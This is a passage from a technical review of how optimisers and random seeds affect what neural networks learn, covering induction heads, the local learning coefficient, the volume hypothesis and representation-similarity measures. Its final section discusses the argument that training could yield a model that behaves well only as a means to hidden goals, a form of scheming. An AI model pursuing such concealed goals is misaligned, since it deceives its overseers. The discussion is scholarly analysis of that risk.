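Singh and colleagues explain their results with a vector version of this model, trained by gradient descent, but they trained the transformer itself with Adam. If Adam behaved like sign descent, all three numbers would grow at full speed from the start, and the long plateau should nearly disappear.

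Minibatch noise may explain why it didn't. As in the earlier comparison of batch sizes, noise slows sign descent when the true slope is tiny, making its average progress roughly proportional to the slope, as in plain SGD. If this is the reason, larger batches should shorten the plateau under Adam, but Singh and colleagues used 32 sequences per batch throughout. Their transformer also has to find the right directions in the residual stream, which the three-number model leaves out.

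The data determined which part delayed the circuit's formation. Matching took longer to learn when there were more kinds of characters, and copying took longer when there were more labels. Neither change slowed the other part. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might therefore delay induction heads in language models, though they did not test this.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses 19 numbers to describe a simplified transformer. Only three grow large during training, and together they implement an induction head. Training only these three gave very similar results, though the head emerged slightly sooner.

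Singh and colleagues' network also formed more induction heads than it needed. The strongest one could solve about 98 per cent of the problems alone, and the others together could do the same without it. With only one head in the second layer, the network still learned the task, but more slowly. The linear-attention model trained with Spectral GD also activated more heads than necessary. However, we can't attribute the extra heads in Singh and colleagues' network to Adam without an SGD run on the same task.

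### Stages and the local learning coefficient

Olsson and colleagues knew which circuit they were looking for. A measure that does not depend on a particular circuit would make hidden changes in a model easier to find. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used such a measure in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. Their measure, the local learning coefficient, estimates how degenerate the loss surface is around a model's weights. A surface is degenerate where the weights can change in some directions without changing the loss.

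Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this volume becomes proportional to $\epsilon^\lambda$, apart from a logarithmic factor in some cases. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. The following values are for simple losses with two weights and a minimum at zero.

| Loss | Shape | $V(\epsilon)$ proportional to | $\lambda$ |
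|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | Bowl | $\epsilon$ | 1 |
| $w_1^2$ | Trough | $\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
| $w_1^4$ | Trough with a flatter floor | $\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 |

A lower $\lambda$ means that more nearby parameter settings are almost as good, so the model is simpler in this sense. For an ordinary quadratic bowl in $d$ dimensions, $\lambda$ is $d/2$.

The local learning coefficient avoids one problem with sharpness, which can differ between settings that give the same output. In the one-dimensional copying network, sharpness differed about fiftyfold between two such settings. The coefficient is 1/2 at both, because in each case moving in one direction changes the loss and moving in the other doesn't.

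Nobody can compute such a volume directly for millions of weights, so Hoogland and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ with a random walk. Starting from the model's weights $w^*$, they take many small gradient steps with added noise, while a weak force pulls the walk back towards $w^*$. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss along the walk}-\text{loss at }w^*\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\beta$ controls the noise. If many nearby settings have a low loss, the walk spends most of its time among them and the estimate is low. On the examples in the table, an ideal walk with a negligible pull gives the right answers. Each direction with a squared loss raises the average by $1/(2n\beta)$, and a direction with a fourth-power loss raises it by $1/(4n\beta)$.

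They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no feed-forward layers, and estimated $\lambda$ at many checkpoints. Wherever the estimate levelled off, they placed a boundary between two stages. This gave five stages, and other measurements connected four of them to recognisable changes:

| Stage | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
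| 2 | Information about position becomes useful, and the model learns common phrases of several tokens |
| 3 | Heads that attend to the previous token form |
| 4 | Induction heads form, and the model starts to make better use of a long context |

The model moves from pairs of neighbouring tokens to short phrases and then to repetitions at any distance. The last two stages come in the order the induction circuit requires. A similar analysis of a transformer trained on in-context regression also found distinct stages. That model first learned to give the best answer possible without the context, then learned to use the examples in the context, and finally specialised to the kind of problem it had seen in training. Runs with other random seeds divided into similar stages.

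The idea of looking for plateaus comes from Bayesian statistics. For large $n$, a Bayesian learner that weighs up all settings of the weights prefers the region where

$$nL+\lambda\log n$$

is lowest, with $L$ for the loss. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 1.00 and a coefficient of 10, while a complex one has 0.99 and 20. The learner prefers the simple solution until it has seen about 9,100 examples, and then switches. But SGD and Adam follow one path through the weights and do not compare all regions at once. Hoogland and colleagues say that the general connection between the two processes remains to be understood.

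The word "drives" in their title therefore overstates their results, which show that the coefficient changes when circuits form but not that degeneracy causes them to form. The coefficient is also defined only at a minimum, but the researchers estimated it throughout training, when the model had usually not reached one. They report that the estimates were stable as long as the pull towards $w^*$ was strong enough. Researchers can still use the coefficient to tell when to look for a new circuit, but they need other tests to identify the circuit.

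### Suppressing an attention pattern

In BERT, a model that fills in masked words, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "the old dog chased a ball", one head might connect "dog" with "old" and another "chased" with "ball". In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT with AdamW and measured how often the best head for each relation picked out the right word.

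This score rose abruptly in all three runs, during a steep drop in the loss between 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the models began to do much better on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. The timing suggests that the models needed the attention pattern to learn the grammar. But runs with a stronger pattern did not end up with better models.

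Chen and colleagues therefore added to the loss a term that grows with the attention between grammatically related words. A positive coefficient on this term suppresses the attention pattern, and a negative one promotes it. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps.

| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss on masked words | Accuracy on sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
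| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing the pattern made the models worse at grammar, so the pattern is probably more than a by-product of training. But the penalty also discourages a model from using attention at all to get information from the related words, which could hurt its grammar even if specialised heads were not essential. The models still scored well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so they must have learned some grammar by other means.

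The last row suggests that the pattern competes with something else the model could learn early. With the pattern suppressed, the loss dropped separately at around 6,000 steps, which Chen and colleagues attribute to an alternative strategy. The benefit of brief suppression was small and was no longer significant after longer training.

The point at which Chen and colleagues lifted the suppression mattered more. The models turned out worst when it was lifted during the alternative transition, rather than before or after. The researchers suggest that an optimisation error during such a transition could do lasting damage. Optimisers with similar average speeds could then produce different models if some handle these transitions better than others. This remains a conjecture, because the researchers changed the loss function rather than the optimiser.

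### The same circuits in models of different sizes

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for known circuits in checkpoints of Pythia, a family of public models in several sizes. One of these circuits completes sentences such as "Ana and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with the recipient's name, here "Ana".

Models of different sizes acquired these abilities after similar numbers of training tokens, and the kinds of attention head involved also appeared at similar points. Once a circuit had formed, its parts tended to stay the same, especially in larger models, but they could still change considerably late in training. Even when its parts changed, the circuit for finding the recipient kept using the same overall algorithm. Larger models used more components for the same task.

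Random starting weights don't seem to change the timing much either. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that previous-token heads appeared at roughly similar checkpoints in every run of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, although each run used a different random seed.

The results of Tigges and colleagues also suggest comparing optimisers by what a model's heads compute together. If heads can swap roles within a single run while the algorithm stays the same, finding a function in different heads under SGD and Adam would not show that the optimisers produce different circuits.

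### The order in which models learn skills

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, using ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters from the OLMo, LLM360 and Pythia projects. They tested about 20 checkpoints of each model, up to the first trillion training tokens, on 91 short tasks. Fifty-three of the tasks were simple, such as putting a word into capitals or naming a country's capital. The others combined several operations, such as translating a word and then reversing its letters.

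A task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where a model's accuracy was above 80 per cent. The models learned the tasks in much the same order, even though they differed in size and training text. The rank correlation between two models' orders (1 if identical) averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64. The models first learned to copy and to answer simple questions about what a pronoun refers to, then to change letters and word forms, then to do tasks that require knowledge, such as translation, and finally to do the harder and combined tasks.

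In 54 of 76 cases, the model learned a combined task no earlier than either of its components. In 19 cases it learned the combined task before one component, and in three before both. Liu and colleagues take this as support for an implicit curriculum, in which models learn skills in a stable order and complex skills build on simpler ones.

The consistency depends on using a fixed accuracy threshold. When they instead measured how long a model took to reach a certain fraction of its own best accuracy, the correlations dropped substantially. They argue that the relative measure is misleading, because a weak model may reach it without being able to do the task. But a fixed threshold mixes the time of learning with the final level of accuracy. Suppose accuracy on two tasks rises as $A(1-e^{-t})$, with $A=1$ for one and $A=0.82$ for the other. Both reach half their final level at $t=0.69$, but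 the first passes 80 per cent at $t=1.61$ and the second only at $t=3.71$. Some of the shared order may therefore arise only because the same tasks are hard for every model.

The checkpoints are also too far apart to show circuits forming. There are 20 over a trillion tokens, so the average gap is about 50 billion tokens. The induction heads that Olsson and colleagues studied had finished forming after about a tenth of that. If a model learns a combined task and its components between the same two checkpoints, the result still counts as consistent with the curriculum.

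Liu and colleagues did find that tasks with similar activations had similar learning curves. For each task, they averaged certain activations over prompts that the model answered correctly. They could then use these averages to predict the curve of a combined task from the curves of other tasks. The predictions explained between 68 and 84 per cent of the variation, depending on the model, but were considerably less accurate when based only on simple tasks. Similar activations may mean that two tasks share part of a circuit, but the study did not trace any circuits.

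### The path through weight space

In *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, Xu (2026) tracked the weights of a 51-million-parameter transformer trained with AdamW on simple children's stories and an artificial retrieval task. Xu subtracted the starting weights from those at each of about 50 checkpoints, then looked for the single direction that accounts for most of these displacements, without first subtracting their mean. That direction explained roughly 60 to 80 per cent of them, depending on the part of the run and the exact calculation.

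A random walk in a space with millions of dimensions produces similar numbers, so they are weak evidence of a strongly preferred direction. The walk's displacements from its starting point overlap because each one contains all the earlier steps. For a long walk with independent steps of equal size, the leading direction explains $8/\pi^2$, or 81 per cent, and 69 per cent if every displacement is first scaled to the same length. Xu's corresponding figures for the full run were 79 per cent without scaling and between 71 and 72 per cent with it.

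Training was not simply a random walk, though. The main directions of the first 4,000 steps and the remaining 6,000 had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.32, whereas independent steps would give a value close to zero. The angle between them was about 71 degrees, so the path also bent considerably. Xu had doubled the weight of the retrieval task at step 4,000, which may have contributed to the bend.

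The paper also claims that this direction comes from the optimiser. Gradients from single minibatches were almost perpendicular to it, while AdamW's updates, summed over 200 steps, had cosines with it of about 0.15 to 0.32 early in training, some 20 to 30 times as large as the gradients' cosines. Summing explains part of this difference. If steps are independent, the sum of 200 of them aligns with the total displacement about 14 times as well as a single step does, since $\sqrt{200}\approx14$. A small gradient along this direction that keeps the same sign would also add up under any optimiser, so a fair comparison would use the sum of 200 raw gradients.

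Xu also trained the same model with SGD. Over steps 600 to 2,000, one direction explained 100 per cent of the movement with SGD, with or without momentum, and 61.5 per cent with AdamW. The movement in other directions disappeared under SGD, although the abstract describes the structure itself as disappearing.

These SGD models had barely learned anything. After 4,000 steps, the validation loss was 8.1 with plain SGD and 5.1 with momentum, compared with 1.6 for AdamW. Weight decay alone could have produced the straight path. With the plain SGD run's settings, it shrinks every weight by about 43 per cent between steps 600 and 2,000, which moves the whole model in a straight line towards zero. Comparing the runs at similar loss does not solve this problem, because SGD with momentum was almost stationary at that loss, while AdamW passed it within its first 200 steps.

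Changing AdamW's settings gives a better test. When Xu lowered $\beta_2$ from 0.99 to 0.80, so that AdamW averaged squared gradients over fewer steps, the leading direction's share fell from 68.8 to 63.8 per cent. The optimiser therefore has a modest influence on the shape of the path. At $\beta_2=0$ the share was 52.5 per cent, but training had broken down and the weights had moved more than 1,000 times as far. With that setting, AdamW divides an average of past gradients by the size of the latest one alone, so the step can become enormous when the latest gradient is tiny.

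None of these measurements shows which circuits the model formed, because two runs could take differently shaped paths and form the same circuit, or take equally straight paths and form different ones.

### One optimiser at a time

Olsson and colleagues changed when induction heads form by altering the architecture, and Singh and colleagues did so by altering the data. Neither group tested whether changing the optimiser would also affect the timing. Singh and colleagues used only Adam, and Chen and colleagues used only AdamW. The public models that Liu and colleagues compared were probably all trained with Adam or AdamW.

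The shared order of learning across these models is therefore hard to interpret. It could come from the statistics of text, in which short patterns are frequent and easy to learn, or from the transformer architecture, which makes some components depend on others. It could also come partly from Adam, which changes how soon a model learns rare tokens. Comparing models that differ in size, data and random seed but share a type of optimiser cannot rule out Adam's influence.

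Studies that follow one known circuit in a language model under two optimisers are hard to find. The closest is the cycle experiment of Dragutinović and colleagues, which compared SGD, Muon, Adam and AdamW on the same small transformer. They suspect that Muon activates all heads at once and so lets different heads learn different skips, although the skips are closely related. They compared losses and the use of heads, but did not identify the circuit each optimiser produced. The plateaus were also fragile, and disappeared under SGD in one of the variants where it failed on the unseen skip.

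Induction heads would be a good test case because Olsson and colleagues' method for identifying them works for any transformer, however it was trained. In the three-number model, Spectral GD would shorten the plateau as much as sign descent does, so a model trained with Muon might form induction heads after a shorter plateau than one trained with SGD. It is less clear whether it would also differ from one trained with AdamW, since minibatch noise could slow both. The test would need checkpoints much closer together than those of most public models, with the first few billion tokens covered in detail.

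## Comparing runs: how much the optimiser decides

Researchers have also compared whole networks trained by different methods, or by the same method from different random weights. One view from this work is that the data and the architecture mostly determine the result. Functions that generalise well take up far more of weight space than the others, so almost any method that fits the data will probably reach one of them. The other view is that the choice of optimiser changes the kind of solution that training reaches.

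### Functions that fill more of weight space

The volume hypothesis holds that if you repeatedly drew all of a network's weights at random and kept only the draws that fit the training data, most of the resulting networks would generalise well, even without an optimiser.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a network has 100 weights. A simple function that fits the data needs 10 of them to lie within a particular tenth of their range and leaves the others free, so it fills $10^{-10}$ of weight space. A complicated function that also fits the data needs 20 weights to be that precise, so it fills $10^{-20}$. Even a million such complicated functions together fill only $10^{-14}$. A random network that fits the data is then 10,000 times as likely to compute the simple function as all the complicated ones combined.

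Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a result of this kind for ReLU networks. They take a large network of width $W$ and depth $D$, with weights drawn uniformly from a bounded range, and keep the draws that match every training label to within a small tolerance. If a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ could explain the data, then with high probability the large network errs on a share of new inputs of at most about

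$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. For a small network of width 10 and depth 3 inside a large one of width 1,000 and depth 10, the numerator is 300,000, whereas the large network has about 9 million weights. The proof works by building the small network into the large one in a great many ways, most of which leave much of the large network free to vary.

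The bound is weaker for noisy data because the network must also fit the wrong labels. In one version, the error is at most about $W$ times the share of corrupted labels. At width $W = 1{,}000$, the bound therefore reaches about 100% once one label in a thousand is wrong. Text is noisy in a similar sense, and a language model doesn't match every token of its training text. The theorem also describes random draws rather than SGD, so experiments have to establish the link to real training.

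### SGD and random sampling

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two directly. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons learned to tell even digits from odd ones using 10,000 MNIST images. They defined a network's function as its labels for 100 test images, which gives $2^{100}$ (about $1.3\times10^{30}$) possible functions. They assumed the network could produce any of these functions while still labelling every training image correctly.

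They trained the network a million times with SGD from different random weights, stopping each run after the first pass with no training errors, and counted how often each function appeared. For comparison, they needed the probability of each function among randomly drawn networks that fit the data. By Bayes' rule, this is

$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{\sum_{g\text{ fits }S}P(g)}$$

for any function $f$ that fits the training set $S$, where $P(f)$ is the share of random weight settings that compute $f$. Drawing networks until one fits 10,000 images would take far too long, so they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that reproduces randomly drawn networks exactly when the layers are infinitely wide.

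The two sets of probabilities were close. The average test error was 1.88 per cent with SGD and 1.61 per cent with random sampling. The 913 functions found in both samples made up 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the random draws. A few tens of functions accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under either method, and their two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten.

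Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement, though with a weaker correlation, when they used Adam to train convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and a recurrent network on 45,000 film reviews. They conclude that SGD is not the main reason networks generalise, and treat the differences between optimisers as a second-order effect.

One of their comparisons shows that the training rule can still affect which functions a method tends to find, even when accuracy is similar. They also sampled from an idealised gradient descent, with infinitely wide layers and infinitesimal steps. Its average error, 1.69 per cent, was close to SGD's, but the functions it found covered only 65.8 per cent of the SGD runs. They suspect that the infinitesimal steps are responsible.

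The larger limitation for studying internal structure is that a function is defined as 100 labels, so two networks count as the same if they agree on those labels, even if their hidden layers differ. Most runs also stopped as soon as they fitted the data, which left little time for gradient noise to move the weights slowly along a set of equally good solutions.

### Training without gradients

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, drew weights at random until a network fitted the data, a method they call guess and check. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, and drew each weight between −1 and 1. The training sets contained only 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. If a random network labelled 32 images by independent coin flips, it would get them all right about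 once in 4.3 billion attempts, so guessing becomes impractical as the training set grows.

On 10,000 test images, the guessed networks did about as well as SGD-trained ones. The task left room for error, since the same LeNet could also fit the training images perfectly while misclassifying every test image.

Chiang and colleagues found this match after normalising the weights of each layer and comparing only networks with a similar training loss. Without controlling for loss, SGD did much better than guessing, because most guesses that classify the training images correctly have a higher loss. The experiment therefore supports the volume hypothesis among solutions with a given loss. It also shows that the optimiser still matters, since SGD reaches low losses that guessing rarely does.

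For larger training sets, with 100 to 1,000 images and ten classes, Chiang and colleagues replaced guessing with searches that change one weight at a time or try random points near the best solution so far. These networks also generalised about as well as SGD-trained ones, which shows that good generalisation doesn't require gradients. But a search that moves step by step doesn't sample weight space evenly, so the researchers acknowledge that this result does not directly support the volume hypothesis.

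Other experiments have given conflicting results. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) notes that networks found by random sampling generalised poorly in one set of experiments, while volume estimates made with methods from molecular simulation supported the hypothesis in another. It also notes that the two sets of experiments used training sets of different sizes. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues said the hypothesis was still an open question for wide and deep networks.

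### Training without noise

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, by gradient descent without minibatch noise. They computed each gradient from all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The table shows the effect of successive changes to the training method.

| Training method | Steps | Validation accuracy |
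|---|---|---|
| SGD, 128 images per step | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, otherwise the same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer, with a new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Also with a limit on the gradient's length | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Also with a gradient penalty and a higher learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The SGD run and the full-batch runs still randomly flipped and cropped the images. To remove this randomness too, the researchers made ten altered copies of every image in advance and used the same copies throughout. The full-batch network then reached 95.11 per cent, against 95.20 per cent for SGD on the same enlarged dataset.

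Minibatch noise is thus unnecessary for good accuracy on this task. Most of the gap came from ordinary difficulties with optimisation, since longer training and the limit on the gradient closed 91 per cent of it. After these changes, the network still made 43 per cent more errors than the SGD network, and closing the rest required the gradient penalty. This penalty is the correction that turns the ordinary loss into the entropic loss, except that the researchers computed it over fixed blocks of images.

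Geiping and colleagues therefore removed the noise and added a penalty to reproduce its predicted effect. Their result is evidence against the idea that randomness has a benefit of its own, but it doesn't show that the optimiser's implicit bias is unimportant. When they added the same penalty to SGD, accuracy barely changed (95.81 per cent), as one would expect if SGD already had the bias.

### The case for choosing an optimiser by its solutions

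In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers judge optimisers too much by speed. A convex loss has a single valley, so every working optimiser reaches the same minimum value, and they differ only in how long they take. A neural network's loss has many valleys, and different optimisers take different paths among them. Pascanu and colleagues want researchers to design optimisers that favour solutions with chosen properties, such as sparse weights or resistance to forgetting, even if this makes training somewhat slower.

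An architecture may be able to represent functions that training cannot reach. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, can in principle carry out any computation. But gradients through many time steps may shrink almost to zero, so gradient descent may never find the weights that some computations need. Likewise, showing that a transformer can compute something does not mean that an optimiser will train it to do so.

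Their main experiment concerns forgetting. A network with one hidden layer learned three versions of MNIST in turn, each with its pixels scrambled in a different order. The researchers compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo from the same starting weights, over ten random seeds, and tuned each optimiser separately. After the third task, Shampoo had the best average accuracy across all three. In a network with 100 hidden units, it also produced activations with a lower effective rank.

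The proposed explanation is that SGD and AdamW update each weight as if the others were fixed. When several weights could each correct the same error, all of them move and the network overshoots. Shampoo takes some account of how weights interact, so it should waste less movement and spread the tasks over fewer directions, leaving more room for later tasks. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not isolate it from the other differences between Shampoo and these optimisers.

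The low rank is surprising because Shampoo is closely related to Muon, which usually gave language models a higher effective rank than AdamW did. Researchers treated high rank in those models as a sign of richer features, whereas low rank is the proposed advantage here. The networks, tasks and stopping rules differ too much to say why the direction reversed, but an optimiser's effect on rank evidently doesn't carry over from one setting to another.

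A further example shows how an optimiser could produce sparse weights. An earlier method, Powerpropagation, replaces each weight $\theta$ with a power of another number $\phi$. For positive weights and a power of two, $\theta=\phi^2$. The gradient for $\phi$ is then $2\phi$ times the gradient for $\theta$, and one small step changes $\theta$ by approximately

$$\Delta\theta\approx2\phi\,\Delta\phi=-4\eta\,\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}.$$

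A weight of 0.01 moves only a hundredth as far as a weight of 1 with the same gradient, so small weights tend to stay small and can be deleted later. Pascanu and colleagues point out that the optimiser could produce this effect without any change to the network, by multiplying each gradient by the size of its weight. They also report that the original method, which does change the network, works much less well with ordinary Adam, which makes sense because Adam's rescaling cancels much of the effect.

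The same equivalence supports an objection they discuss, that there may be no need to design new optimisers if rewriting the network can produce any such effect. They accept the equivalence but answer that developers often start from a pretrained model and can choose how to fine-tune it but can't change its architecture. They also address the objection that networks should learn everything from data, replying that every training method already has biases, whether or not anyone chose them.

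Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method. The examples make it plausible that optimisers can select for useful properties, but they come from small image networks and an existing method for sparsity. They do not measure the size of the effect in language models.

### What changes with the random seed

A difference between two optimisers is weak evidence that the choice of optimiser matters unless it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same optimiser. The random seed determines the starting weights and often the order of the data, so researchers can measure the variation between runs by repeating a run with new seeds. Many of the language-model comparisons used only one run per optimiser, so they did not measure this variation.

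Mingard and colleagues' million SGD runs amount to a large study of how seeds affect training. Different seeds produced different functions, but most runs produced one of the same few tens of functions, and a typical network mislabelled about two of the 100 test images. Circuits can also form at similar times across seeds, as the previous-token heads do in the smallest Pythia model.

Some effects of the seed are present before training starts. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave untrained transformers thousands of sequences of random tokens and recorded which token each model rated most likely to come next. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, an unbiased model would predict each token for about 0.002 per cent of the sequences. In a GPT-2 model with 1.2 billion parameters, the most common prediction accounted for up to 10.2 per cent. With one seed,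 this token was the same at every sequence length tested, while another seed produced a different token. The bias was far weaker in a small Llama-style model, where the most common prediction never exceeded 0.09 per cent.

The feed-forward layers start the effect. The outputs of a ReLU have a positive average, so the vectors for unrelated inputs share a common direction. After one simplified layer, their expected cosine similarity is $1/\pi$, or about 0.32. An untrained attention head then averages over all earlier positions. This leaves the shared part alone but divides the variance of the unrelated parts by the number of positions $T$, so the similarity between two sequences becomes

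$$\frac{1/\pi}{1/\pi+(1-1/\pi)/T}=\frac{T}{T+\pi-1}.$$

For 128 positions this is 0.98. The final vector therefore points in nearly the same direction whatever the input. The output matrix turns that direction into a preference for certain tokens, and the random weights determine which ones.

Li and colleagues report that these preferences persist through training well enough to identify a model's starting weights, even among models trained the same way. They also report that this averaging, which affects early and late positions differently, partly explains why attention heads tend to favour the first token.

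A fingerprint can reliably identify a model's seed without being important to the model's behaviour. Suppose we compare a trained model's preferences over 50,000 tokens with those of an untrained model, assuming that tokens vary independently. A correlation of 0.02 would be more than four times the size expected by chance, but would account for only 0.04 per cent of the variation. So training could erase nearly all of the initial preference and still leave enough to recognise the seed. The result does show that training doesn't make models with different seeds identical.

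### Measuring whether two models are alike

Comparing hidden layers is harder than comparing outputs, because the coordinates of two networks have no natural correspondence. One simple method pairs up the coordinates and calculates how strongly each pair correlates over many inputs. Another trains a linear readout on one model's activations to predict the other's. A third, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the activation matrices $X$ and $Y$, which have one row per input and columns shifted to mean zero:

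$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|^2}{\|X^\top X\|\,\|Y^\top Y\|},$$

with Euclidean norms. CKA is high when the inputs that one model represents similarly are also those that the other represents similarly. It doesn't change if one rotates all the activations or multiplies them by the same number.

The table shows how these methods can disagree by comparing Model A with three other models. The symbols $p$, $q$ and $r$ stand for three unrelated properties of the input, each with variance one. Model A has two hidden coordinates, $10p$ and $q$.

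| Other model's activations | Average correlation of paired coordinates | CKA | Share of $p$ and $q$ that a linear readout recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's, rotated by 45 degrees | 0.55 | 1.00 | 100% |
| $(p,\;10q)$ | 1.00 | 0.02 | 100% |
| $(10p,\;r)$ | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |

The model with activations $(p,10q)$ contains the same information as model A but scales up the other property, and its CKA with model A is close to 0. The model with $(10p,r)$ contains no information about $q$, yet its CKA with model A is close to 1 because $p$ dominates both. An outlier dimension whose value varies between tokens could have the same effect in a language model. All four models have an effective rank of 1.36, so effective rank wouldn't distinguish them.

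The right measure depends on what one wants to know. Pairing coordinates can reveal the axis alignment that Adam produces, which CKA is designed not to detect. A linear readout shows what information is present but, as in the pixel experiment, not how much the model relies on it.

These distinctions resolve some of the apparent conflict between the two views. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists common representations across models among the reasons to expect a general theory of training. Models can share representations in this sense even if the optimiser strongly influences the basis. Two runs of Arditi and colleagues' copying network with equal noise have hidden vectors that are rotations of each other, so their CKA is 1 although their coordinates need not match. Even with noise variances of 1.6 and 0.4, CKA between the solution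 the noise selects and the one with zero weights is 0.95 for inputs of equal variance, so a high score would hide most of the noise's effect.

Comparing models layer by layer can also make them look less alike than they are. If one model completes a computation in its third layer and another in its fifth, their fourth layers may differ sharply even though both models use the same method. The same problem arises within a single run when a circuit keeps its algorithm but the attention heads that implement it change, as in the Pythia models.

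### Where volume cannot be the answer

The two views do conflict over some results. The architecture and the range of weights considered determine the volume each function fills, and the data determine which functions fit them. The optimiser affects neither. If two optimisers start from the same distribution of weights, fit the same data perfectly, and still reliably reach different functions, volume alone can't explain the difference.

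This happened in Dragutinović and colleagues' routing task, where both SGD and Spectral GD fitted the 14 training combinations but only SGD's network handled the other 35. Volume might still explain one of these outcomes, depending on whether most networks that fit the training combinations share a code, but it can't explain both.

Mingard and colleagues found a close match between SGD and random sampling, which is compatible with this result because their test images came from the same source as their training images. After training on ten thousand images, a network may have few likely ways to label another hundred of the same kind. Training data that omit whole combinations leave many more possible outputs for the unseen cases, so the optimiser has more influence on which ones the network learns. One could test this by repeating their experiment on the routing task, with the 35 unseen combinations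 as the test set, and measuring how often SGD, Spectral GD and random sampling find the shared code.

We can't give the optimiser a fixed percentage of the credit for how a model turns out. Multiplying each weight's gradient by the weight's size, which changes the optimiser, has nearly the same effect as rewriting the weights as squares, which changes the architecture. The optimiser's share also depends on which optimisers we compare and whether we look at test labels, unseen combinations or hidden coordinates.

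### Counting possible goals

The same question arises in a dispute about AI safety. Joe Carlsmith has examined the argument that SGD is more likely to produce a model that behaves well in training as a means to some other end than one that behaves well for its own sake, because many more goals would lead to the first kind of behaviour. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply that similar counting would wrongly predict that neural networks don't generalise. Mingard and colleagues' experiment illustrates Belrose and Pope's point. Over half of the possible functions that fit the training images mislabel between 47 and 53 of the 100 test images, yet trained networks mislabel about two. A simple count of functions is therefore a poor guide to what SGD will find, and each function has to be weighted by how likely training is to reach it. This objection removes a reason to expect bad goals but gives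 no reason to expect good ones. Nobody has measured how much of weight space different goals would fill in a language model. The optimiser could matter too, because the data don't determine which goal a model learns when several would produce the same behaviour in training.
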